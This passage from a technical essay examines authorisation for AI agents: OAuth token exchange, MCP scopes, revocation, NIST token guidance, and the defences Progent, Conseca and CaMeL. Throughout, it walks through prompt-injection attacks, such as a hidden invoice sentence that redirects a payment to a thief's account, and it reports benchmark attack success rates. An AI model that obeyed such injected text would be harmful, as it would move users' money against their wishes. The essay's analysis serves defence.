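Under the last rule, if the MCP server in front of the finance system needs to call the bank, it must obtain its own token rather than take the common shortcut of forwarding the agent's. Otherwise the bank would accept a token meant for a different service, and every server in the chain could reuse the token it received.

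An agent may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. Under the revisions listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must therefore check that the issuer's name, if a response includes it, matches the one they expected. They must also never reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata observed that none of the six changes to authorisation involves a fundamentally new idea. This supports the view that existing standards can serve agents if developers apply them consistently.

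MCP requires less identity information than RFC 8693 can provide. Its authorisation rules are based on a list of standards that includes neither token exchange nor DPoP. An agent can comply while using a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, and the rules don't require the token to name the agent as an actor. In March, the OpenID Foundation group described DPoP and workload identity for MCP as draft extensions still under development. For programs that run on the user's machine, the rules advise developers to take credentials from the local environment instead, which is convenient but recreates the local-account problem that NIST criticised.

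MCP has a procedure for permissions that nobody predicted an agent would need. When Maria's agent tries to read the credit note, its request fails, and the finance system should reply that the token has insufficient scope and name the missing scope, such as "credit_notes.read". An agent that acts for a user should then ask the authorisation server for a token that includes that scope. Because the finance system identifies the missing permission when the agent needs it, no administrator has to guess N, the permissions the task needs, before the work starts.

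This reduces the shortfall in permissions but tends to build up excess ones. The new request should combine the missing scopes the service has just named with those the agent has already requested, so that the agent does not lose permissions it may need again. Because no step removes permissions, an agent that stays connected for weeks could go from 5 permissions back to 24, even if each request is reasonable, unless the organisation ends the grant after each payment run.

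An attacker can exploit the same procedure. If the hidden sentence in an invoice makes the agent try to change bank details, the finance system can return the name of the scope needed for that too, but it can't determine whether the task requires the change. If Maria has to approve the larger scope, stopping the change depends on her noticing that "suppliers.write" is an unusual permission for paying invoices.

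Some organisations will not leave access decisions to Maria. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization, under which the employer's identity provider decides who can use which MCP servers. According to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's blog post on rohitraj.tech, the extension appeared on 18 June, uses the identity assertion grant, and can give access to every approved server when the user logs in. Staff see fewer prompts, but an agent that receives access to every approved server at login holds much access it will not need that day.

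### A second agent and a third

Suppose that the credit note is not in the finance system. The invoice agent asks a records agent to find it, and the records agent asks an archive agent to open an old scan. Each agent should get a token with less authority than the one before:

| Agent | Service that accepts its token | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Finance system | The five payment operations, and reading credit notes |
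| Records agent | Records service | Reading credit notes for supplier 118 |
| Archive agent | Scan archive | Opening one scanned credit note |

The first set of permissions should contain the second, and the second should contain the third. The OpenID Foundation group recommends narrowing permissions this way at every handover. A mistake by the archive agent could then expose only one document, and an instruction hidden in the scan could not make that agent pay anyone.

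RFC 8693 allows the narrowing but does not require it. The standard does not define what a token's permissions mean, so an authorisation server has no general way to test whether G₃ is contained in G₂. For example, the scan archive may have only one scope, "archive.read", which opens every document it holds. In one sense, that is far more than "reading credit notes for supplier 118". Someone has to map one service's permissions to another's, and strict narrowing could block the work altogether if no equivalent exists.

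A careless request can also widen access. Under RFC 8693, a client that asks for several scopes at several services in one token request is asking for every scope at every service. If the records agent needs to read from the archive and write to the finance system, and requests both in one token, it also asks for permission to write to the archive and read from the finance system. Two separate requests would avoid this.

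The token can preserve the history by placing one "act" field inside another. The archive agent's token would contain:

```json
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "archive-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the current request, and the innermost acted first. An investigator can follow the chain back to Maria. But under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, so the scan archive must decide on access using just the current actor and the token's main fields. If the records agent is compromised, the scan archive cannot refuse a request because it came through that agent. The authorisation server would have to apply such a policy earlier, when deciding whether to issue the token. The chain is the authorisation server's account of who acted, and the agents have not signed any of it.

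Two drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 try to fill these gaps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain. It does not specify whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear twice. They propose six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. Partial disclosure would let Maria's organisation hide its internal agents from the storage company, but the company would then have less information if something went wrong. In the other draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) aims to standardise how different kinds of token represent and classify actors. At present, a service that sees "records-agent" has no standard way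 to tell whether it is a language model or a conventional script.

The drafts by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues do not have the standing of RFC 8693. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it expires after about six months unless its author renews it. McGuinness's April version expired on 1 November, and the version by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December.

When a delegation chain crosses organisations, they must also decide whose tokens to trust. The storage company has to decide whether Maria's login system is a legitimate issuer and what it may certify. Companies often handle this by exchanging keys and maintaining lists by hand. The OpenID Foundation group proposes using OpenID Federation, in which a body that both sides trust signs statements about which issuers are genuine and what limits apply to them. The Foundation has an interest in its own standard, but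 the group acknowledged that the standard would not prevent prompt injection.

OAuth also assumes that each agent works for one person at a time. The group gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. The agent could have only the permissions that all twelve share, but there may be almost none if one member is a new intern. It could instead have every permission that any member has, but then the intern could ask it for anything the director is allowed to see, which is the fault AC-6(8) is meant to prevent. Checking only the requester's permissions would avoid both problems, but the agent posts its answer where all twelve can read it, so some members could see information they aren't permitted to access.

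### Why revocation is hard

If Maria notices something wrong at 10:04 and withdraws her consent, the three agents may not stop. The finance system may check tokens by verifying a signature, without contacting the server that issued them. This check is fast and works even when the login system is down, but it cannot detect that a token has been withdrawn, so the finance system will accept the token until 10:05.

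Token exchange can prolong the problem, because RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Suppose each token lasts one hour. The invoice agent gets its token at 10:00, the records agent exchanges it at 10:59, and the archive agent exchanges that one at 11:58. The last token is valid until 12:58. In general, a chain of k tokens with lifetime L can last almost k × L, even if Maria withdrew her consent in the first few minutes, if nobody passed that information on. An authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from. RFC 8693 permits this limit but does not require it, and the limit may cut off a long job.

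Three other remedies also have drawbacks. The finance system could check the token with the authorisation server at every request, which makes revocation almost immediate but slows each request and ties the two systems together. The authorisation server could send notices when it revokes a token, but this works only for services that subscribe to them. Or the organisation could issue tokens that last only a few minutes, as the OpenID Foundation group recommends for most agent operations. Its members had found production systems where agents used tokens with four-month lifetimes.

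Delegation makes revocation more precise. Because invoice-agent-7 has its own identity, an administrator can disable it without affecting Maria's account. If the agent had been impersonating her, the authorisation server might have had to cancel her sessions too. Revocation would not reverse the 10:02 payment in either case.

### NIST's token guidance

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced the final version of IR 8587, its guidelines on protecting tokens, written with CISA. The December 2025 draft received nearly 250 comments, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*. The guidelines are aimed at federal agencies and their cloud providers.

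The main concern is forgery. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes NIST's example of foreign attackers who used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Anyone with such a key can write anything in a token. They could name Maria as the subject and an agent that never ran as the actor, and the signature would still pass the finance system's check. The reliability of the delegation record therefore depends on how well the authorisation server protects its signing key.

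Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* describes the principal recommendations:

- Before giving access, a service should verify the token's signing key, issuer, audience and period of validity.
- For systems of moderate impact or higher, providers must keep signing keys in hardware or otherwise isolated storage.
- In high-impact systems, providers should isolate the signing operation itself, and use a key for no more than 90 days. For other systems NIST recommends less than a year.

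The guidance also addresses token lifetimes, revocation, logging and protection against the reuse of stolen tokens, according to Help Net Security.

Despite words like "must", an organisation has to follow the guidance only if a policy or contract makes it mandatory. The final version is also less prescriptive than the draft, which had required dedicated hardware modules for signing in high-impact systems. It offers only high-level considerations on AI agents. It mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one, so it largely excludes the API keys that many agents still use. This gap matters because the OpenID Foundation group reported in March that most language models themselves could be reached only with an API key.

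According to Biometric Update, the authors concede that system-wide revocation is not always possible when services check tokens on their own. They make cloud providers responsible for issuing and signing tokens, and agencies responsible for access policies and monitoring. Providers and agencies must both take part in responding to a compromised token.

### Tokens designed for agents

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with agent-specific credentials, so that tokens name the agent and also describe it and its instructions. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the person, as OpenID Connect already does. The second identifies the agent and can carry information about it. The third, a delegation token, links the two and states the limits on what the agent may do. The actor field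 in RFC 8693, by comparison, only identifies the actor.

They also proposed translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. Maria might write "pay this week's approved invoices, but only to accounts we have paid before", and software would turn this into formal rules that an administrator could inspect before the agent began. This is attractive because Maria knows what she wants far better than she knows the names of the 40 operations. The translation could be wrong, but if the software makes it before the agent opens any invoice, the hidden sentence cannot influence it. The rules still would not mention credit notes unless someone thought of them.

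*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) goes further and derives the agent's identity from a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration. If someone alters the prompt or adds a tool, the checksum changes and the authorisation server can refuse the altered agent. This addresses the OpenID Foundation group's complaint that identity frameworks ignore an agent's prompt. But every routine update also creates a new identity, which makes it harder to follow one agent over months, something SpruceID wanted to do. The checksum presumably doesn't cover an invoice that the agent opens while working, so reading a doctored one would leave it unchanged.

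Goswami's tokens also bind each action to a verifiable statement of the user's intent, and can identify the workflow step that the action belongs to. This comes closer than any scope to what NIST asked for in February. It works best when the workflow is known beforehand, as with the weekly payments.

### A valid token and an unwanted payment

Suppose the sentence in tiny, pale type on the invoice is now an instruction to pay a new account without changing the supplier's record. Maria's organisation has set up its controls well. SPIRE has confirmed the agent's identity, and Maria has consented to the scopes. The token names both Maria and the agent, is valid only at the finance system and expires in five minutes. The agent signs its DPoP proof with the right key and requests a payment, which its scope allows, so the finance system accepts the request and pays the thief.

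The log will show that invoice-agent-7, rather than Maria herself, made the payment on her behalf at 10:02. It can't establish that she wanted that payment, because the token records only that she allowed the agent to create payments. The authorisation server, not Maria, signs the token, so the signature is evidence only of what the server recorded about her consent. Showing that a person approved a particular payment requires a signed record of intent, which payment companies have begun to develop.

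A Rich Authorization Request could have stopped the fraud if software had filled in the payee and amount from the organisation's records before the agent opened the invoice. The token would then specify the account on file, and the finance system could refuse any other. If the agent wrote the request after reading the invoice, the request would contain the thief's account number. Maria would see a precise, ordinary-looking payment of $4,200, and if she approved it, the authorisation server would issue a token permitting the fraudulent payment.

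In Maria's dispute with a supplier, software cannot fill in the settlement amount in advance because the agent hasn't worked it out yet. The agent's token therefore has to leave the amount open or allow a range, and it would authorize even a bad settlement within that range.

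## Progent: permissions written for each task

An administrator cannot draft new rules every time Maria gives her agent a job, but a language model can read her request and predict which tools the job will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy when the task arrives and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the policy without using a language model.

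### How Progent checks a tool call

A policy is a list of rules. In the first version of the paper, each rule has five parts:

- An effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid".
- The tool to which the rule applies.
- Conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a limit on an amount or a list of permitted recipients.
- A fallback, which determines what happens if Progent blocks the call.
- A priority number, which settles conflicts between rules.

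Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 731 from supplier 118. With invented names and values, and leaving out the fallbacks, the policy might be:

```
forbid  update_bank_details  when { true }                    priority 2
allow   list_invoices        when { status == "approved" }    priority 1
allow   read_invoice         when { invoice == "731" }        priority 1
allow   look_up_supplier     when { supplier == "118" }       priority 1
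allow   create_payment       when { supplier == "118" and
                                    account == "20-4471" and
                                    amount == 4200 }          priority 1
allow   mark_as_paid         when { invoice == "731" }        priority 1
```

Each time the agent calls a tool, Progent follows the same procedure:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It sorts them by priority, and puts "forbid" before "allow" where priorities are equal.
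3. It goes down the list to the first rule whose conditions the call meets. If that rule says "allow", the call goes ahead, and if it says "forbid", Progent blocks the call.
4. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

The agent reads the invoice and calls create_payment with supplier 118, account 20-4471 and $4,200. Progent finds one rule for the tool and allows the payment because all three of the rule's conditions hold. If a sentence hidden in the invoice causes the agent to use account 66-9020 instead, the account condition fails, no other rule covers the tool, and Progent blocks the payment at step 4.

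Step 4 is default denial. It would also stop the agent from reading a credit note, because the policy has no rule for that. If the policy writer forgets an "allow" rule, the agent ends up with too few permissions rather than too many.

The fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the agent a message. Shi and colleagues use the message by default. It explains why Progent blocked the call, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request. The agent can keep trying, but every attempt has to pass the same check. Progent checks only the calls that go through it, so if a user installs it as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools, calls to the agent's built-in tools can bypass it.

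### Revising the policy during a run

Progent combines general rules that people write for every task, such as the ban on changing bank details, with rules that a model writes for the particular task. The model writes its rules after reading only the user's request and the tool definitions. Shi and colleagues assume that the request is honest, so an attacker cannot influence the model's initial policy.

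A user's request often lacks the details needed for a narrow rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple based on past transactions. The agent does not know Apple's account number, so the first policy must allow transfers to any recipient. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, Progent restricts transfers to that account. In another example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to someone's blog, and can read it only if the policy is expanded to allow it.

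Progent handles both kinds of change as follows:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need updating. The model sees the request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result cannot affect this decision.
2. If an update may be necessary, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. In the latest version of the paper, an SMT solver compares the two policies. A solver of this type determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, so it can establish whether the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked.
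4. If there is no such call, the update is a narrowing and Progent applies it. Otherwise it is an expansion, and Progent refers it to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting.

In the earlier notation, an update from G₁ to G₂ is a narrowing if G₂ is contained in G₁. Adding permission to read a credit note would be an expansion, so Maria could decide whether to allow it. MCP's procedure for missing scopes only adds permissions, whereas Progent can also remove them without asking anyone. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' experiments were expansions, so a human approver would have had few to review.

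### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether agents can do their work under prompt injection attacks. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 task-attack pairings, presumably because the benchmark has grown. The agents work in simulated offices, banks, travel sites and Slack channels, with hostile instructions placed where outside text would naturally appear, such as in an email or a file. Fixed code then checks the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

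Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. Shi and colleagues report that agents still completed about as many tasks. In this setting, a model wrote the policies, and a careless simulated user approved every expansion and supplied no list of trusted recipients. Results differed in other settings.

| Setting | How Progent treats updates | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
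| No defence | Not applicable | 39.9% |
| Fixed policy | Keeps the first policy throughout | Below 39.9%, but worse than automatic approval |
| Automatic approval | Accepts narrowings and expansions | 1.0% |
| Automatic denial | Accepts narrowings, rejects expansions | Slightly lower than automatic approval |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Accepting every update was safer than accepting none, because most updates narrowed the policy. The 0% for manual approval is based on the assumption that the reviewer never allows unrestricted transfers and always rejects malicious addresses.

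On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark in which attackers can also add a malicious tool, model-written policies cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules cut the rate to 0%, but whoever wrote them knew which tools to trust, and a real administrator might not.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that revises the policy. One attack told the model to allow all tools if it was updating a policy. Another added a reminder to permit whatever the injected task required, and a third used an automated program to search for effective wording. In the first version of the paper, these attacks raised the attack success rate from 2.2% to at most 4.0%, and the latest version also reports only marginal increases. These results are encouraging, but the people who built the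 defence chose the attacks.

The Progent evaluation also left out two AgentDojo attacks that mislead an agent into booking a different, legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop these attacks because the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

### Open permissions that no attack used

A low attack rate does not prove that a policy is narrow, because the agent may have ignored a hidden instruction and never made a harmful call that the policy would have allowed. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the policies directly by generating 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's tasks, most of them tool calls that the task did not need, and recording whether Progent and four other defences would allow each call.

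They weighted the unneeded calls by harm, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. Their measure of excess is:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls

Suppose there are only two unneeded calls, a read with weight 1 and a payment to a stranger with weight 27. A policy's leakage is 1/28, or about 4%, if it allows only the read, and 27/28, or about 96%, if it allows only the payment.

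| Progent's result | Claude Sonnet 5 writes the policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage with updates | 10.3% | 13.1% |
| Leakage with a fixed policy | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Needed calls allowed, averaged over tasks | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| Tasks with every needed call allowed | 70 of 92 | 64 of 92 |
| Attacks the policy would admit | 34 of 609 | 36 of 609 |
| Tasks completed without Progent | 87.6% | 87.6% |
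| Tasks completed with Progent | 87.6% | 82.5% |

These figures support Shi and colleagues' main claims. Updates made the policy narrower without blocking noticeably more of the needed calls, and with the stronger policy writer, Progent did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The shortfall in the 70 of 92 is less serious than it looks, because a policy that Sharma and colleagues wrote from the benchmark's own solutions reached only 71, and a working agent can respond to a denial by trying another route. Sharma co-wrote AC4A, one of the competing defences, but it completed far fewer tasks than Progent, so there is no sign that the test favoured it.

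The excess is still large. The policy written from the benchmark's solutions had a leakage of 0.2%, about a fiftieth of Progent's. A list of the right tools with no limits on their arguments had 35.5%. In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Progent's policy specified the right tool and the right standing order but did not fix the amount, so it allowed 0, 0.01 and a badly formatted 12,000 as well as 1,200.

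Progent also refused 325 of 1,432 calls that an agent was entitled to make, although not all of the refused calls were essential. For 16 calls, whether Progent allowed the call depended on which of two legitimate orders the agent worked in, because a policy narrowed to fit one step blocked another step that the task still allowed.

When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on identical input, any two runs of Progent agreed on only 92.5% to 95.3% of decisions. Progent enforces a given policy deterministically, but the model may write a different policy when given the same request again. Progent therefore falls short of the determinism that NIST's tenets call for, unless the organisation saves and reuses a policy that someone has checked.

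### When untrusted text reaches the policy writer

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's update may relax the rules if a tool returns hostile text. The solver in the latest version largely addresses this, provided that someone reviews the updates it classifies as expansions of permissions. If a doctored invoice leads the model to allow changes to bank details, the solver classifies that update as an expansion regardless of the model's justification.

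The solver does not protect against a harmful narrowing. Suppose Maria's request contained no account number, so the first policy lets the agent pay supplier 118 at any account. The agent opens the doctored invoice, and the model restricts payments to the account printed on it. This update only removes options, so Progent applies it without asking Maria, even under the setting that rejects all expansions. The policy now allows a payment to the thief but blocks a payment to the supplier.

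To prevent this, a developer could require that account numbers come only from the supplier records. Shi and colleagues' example of the payment to Apple also relies on a trusted source. But the developer has to decide beforehand which sources to trust for which values, and the solver cannot do that.

### Policies from trusted context only

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that keeps all untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. That model works only from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. The agent can read any text, but nothing it reads changes the policy. Each rule comes with a written reason, so a person can check whether the rule matches its purpose.

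In Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype, the trusted information included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files. Trusting more information allows more precise rules but gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. They point out that even an email address is long enough to contain one.

The researchers gave an agent 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files, and ran each set five times. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned every change. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The trial was small, the researchers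 wrote the tasks themselves, and they call the results preliminary.

One of Progent's sample policies permits too much because of an error. A user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the model writes a rule meant to limit recipients to work.com addresses. The rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", so it would also accept one ending in "@work.com.example", which an outsider could own. The written reason for the rule, that recipients must be on the work email list, is sensible, so a reviewer who read only the reason would miss the mistake.

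Conseca could work well for Maria's weekly payments, since the organisation's own records supply the amounts and accounts. It would do worse if only the invoice itself mentioned a credit note. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, contrasts Conseca with DRIFT, which can revise its constraints during a run. Shi and colleagues criticise both systems for not verifying model-written policies with a solver. The lack of verification matters less for Conseca, because its policy doesn't change after the task begins.

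Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can miss harm that comes from repetition, such as sending thousands of emails when sending one may be harmless. The sample Progent policy for invoice 731 has the same gap, because it would allow the $4,200 payment twice unless an update removed the permission after the first payment.

### Rules that change when events occur

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), from NIST's list of candidate standards, changes permissions without a language model. It represents users, resources and their attributes as points in a graph. Links in the graph determine who can do what, and explicit prohibitions can override them. An administrator can also write "obligations", each of which pairs an event with a change to the graph. For Maria's agent, two obligations might be:

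- When the agent opens an approved invoice whose record lists a credit note, let it read that credit note.
- When the agent creates the payment for an invoice, withdraw its permission to pay that invoice again.

The first handles the permission missing from the original five, and the second prevents the duplicate payment. A sentence hidden in the invoice cannot trigger either directly, because both depend on events and records in the finance system rather than on a model's reading. The same event always produces the same change, which is not true of Progent's updates.

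The administrator still has to know that invoices can refer to credit notes, but doesn't have to know which invoices will. In Maria's dispute with a supplier, there may be no event that reliably indicates which letter the agent should read next. Obligations suit work that varies in a limited number of familiar ways, but a model-written policy is more useful when the variation is open-ended.

### How accurately models predict permissions

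The quality of a model-written policy depends on how well the model predicts N, the permissions the task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this on requests from a fictional company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the minimum it needed from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests, then tested it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 others. Claude Haiku 4.5 received six examples and no further training.

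| Result on 100 test requests | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Withheld at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for blocking requests in a real company: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. Most of the unneeded permissions the small model granted were for reading databases, email and internal documents. The needed permissions it failed to grant were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen permissions, so no simple rule would fix the problem.

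Even so, predicting permissions for each task removed much more risk than assigning them by role. When access is weighted by severity, department limits alone removed 27.9% of what an agent with every permission would have. Adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes needed permissions that the model wrongly withheld, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

The data are synthetic, and each request has one correct set of permissions that does not change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the authority an agent needs may change as its work reveals new subgoals. A model that fails on a fifth of requests when the correct permissions are fixed would presumably do worse when they depend on a document it has not yet read.

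A model that predicts the right permissions must also express them correctly. *Reparo* (2026) tested policies that models wrote from the contents of software repositories. After automatic repair, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid code, but they agreed with separately generated tests on only 82.0% to 86.5% of decisions in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego, two common policy languages. In OpenFGA, another policy language, agreement was at least 98.2%. Some disagreements may be mistakes in the tests, and the models worked from repositories rather than employees' requests. Even so, a validator that accepts nearly every policy would miss most of these errors.

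*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes typical errors that models make when writing policies in Rego. For example, a model asked to give access to "the assigned nurse" may give it to every nurse. With a single prompt, a model left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. This was the baseline that the paper's own method was meant to beat, so a better prompt might omit fewer conditions.

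In the same test, 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something contained no working "deny" rule and relied on default denial. For Maria's agent, default denial would block changes to bank details at first, but if a later update allowed them by mistake, no "deny" rule would override it. This is why the sample Progent policy has an explicit ban with a higher priority.

*MetaPermit* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. The model answers five fixed questions about a proposed call, including whether the user's goal requires the tool and whether the arguments fit that goal, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. People can check those rules once and reuse them. But if the model wrongly answers that the thief's account fits Maria's goal, the rules will base the decision on that mistake.

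Telling an agent to restrain itself is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model explicitly told to use the least privilege necessary was safe in only 689 of 1,020 runs on unfamiliar types of task. After special training, all 1,020 runs were safe, though this result comes from the most stable of three training attempts, and the paper suggests that its tasks lacked variety.

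### Default denial with existing engines

Besides Progent, an organisation can use Cedar or Open Policy Agent to deny tool calls by default. Cedar, which came from Amazon, denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides every permit. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine that uses the Rego language, in which the policy writer normally states the default explicitly. Either can make the access decisions for a zero trust gateway.

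Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages do not suit the changing behaviour of agents. Cedar can express the conditions on the $4,200 payment, so the difficulty lies in deciding when to change the rules. An organisation could in principle also check whether an update expands an agent's permissions, as Progent does, by using the mathematical analysis that SpruceID proposed for Cedar.

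Few products seem to work this way yet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observed in May that fine-grained permission control remained uncommon in practice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and compared them with five commercial agents. The commercial agents often enforced permissions by asking the user, and their only alternative to constant requests tended to be another AI model that judged the agent's actions. Most of these agents let users keep control of permissions as the work went on, but few of the research systems let a user edit or revoke a permission after granting it. Maria would need to do that if she noticed that the policy for invoice 731 contained the wrong account.

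## CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that settles an agent's steps in advance. Progent, by contrast, lets the agent choose each step and adjusts the rules as the work goes on. In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent opens any outside document, and ordinary software then runs the program. If Maria asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices, her request determines which actions it can take, and text in an invoice cannot add others.

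### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the system builds on a pattern he proposed in 2023. Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, divided an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model directs the tools but sees only the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program, which for Maria's invoices might look like this (with invented tool names):

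```python
for item in list_invoices(status="approved"):
    document = read_invoice(item.number)
    details = query_quarantined_llm(
        "Find the account number and amount due in this invoice.",
        document, output_schema=PaymentDetails)
    create_payment(supplier=item.supplier,
                   account=details.account,
                   amount=details.amount)
    mark_as_paid(item.number)
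```

The work then goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only Maria's request and the tool descriptions.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call itself. It stores the text of each invoice in the variable `document`, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the document and returns an account number and an amount, in the format the program specifies.
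4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so `details.account` carries a tag showing that it came from an invoice.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags "capabilities". They describe data, whereas SpruceID's capabilities are permissions that an agent holds.

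### A new action and a wrong value

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden sentence telling the payer to update the supplier's bank details. The quarantined model may accept the instruction, but it has no tool for changing anything and the program contains no call to `update_bank_details`, so the attack fails however persuasive the sentence is.

Now suppose the invoice has no hidden sentence but lists account 66-9020, when the supplier's real account is 20-4471. The quarantined model correctly extracts that number, and the program pays the thief. As *SPA* (2026) points out, such an attack needs no malicious instruction, because the agent follows the steps the user intended. Willison's original pattern had this weakness too, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding it.

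Stopping the second attack requires a policy on data. Maria's organisation could allow `create_payment` only when the account number comes from Maria or from the supplier records. The interpreter would then refuse to pay 66-9020, and the invoice would stay unpaid. A better program would take nothing from the invoice:

```python
for item in list_invoices(status="approved"):
    record = look_up_supplier(item.supplier)
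    create_payment(supplier=item.supplier,
                   account=record.account,
                   amount=item.amount)
    mark_as_paid(item.number)
```

This version pays the right account whatever the invoice contains, if the organisation's records are correct. However, the privileged model could easily write the first version. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the planning model in systems like CaMeL does not know which policies the software will enforce.

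One remedy is to check the program before running it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert it into a map of its possible states and use a model checker, a program that examines every path through the map. They give this rule as an example:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on an untrusted source. The first invoice program breaks this rule. The checker would return the path that breaks it, and the privileged model would try again using a description of that path, perhaps producing the second version. This all happens before the agent makes any tool call. The checker can also require that something eventually happens, such as marking an invoice as paid after paying it. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe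 programs.

Someone still has to choose the policy, and a single payment policy may not suit every task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) examines the policy CaMeL used on AgentDojo, which roughly required the recipient of a payment to come only from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay an emailed bill and only the bill says whom to pay, this policy blocks a genuine payment. It can also permit an inflated one. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a doctored web page can raise the amount, and the policy still permits the payment because the user named Joe.

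### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the property CaMeL protects, control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan can contain branches, and untrusted data may affect which branch the agent takes.

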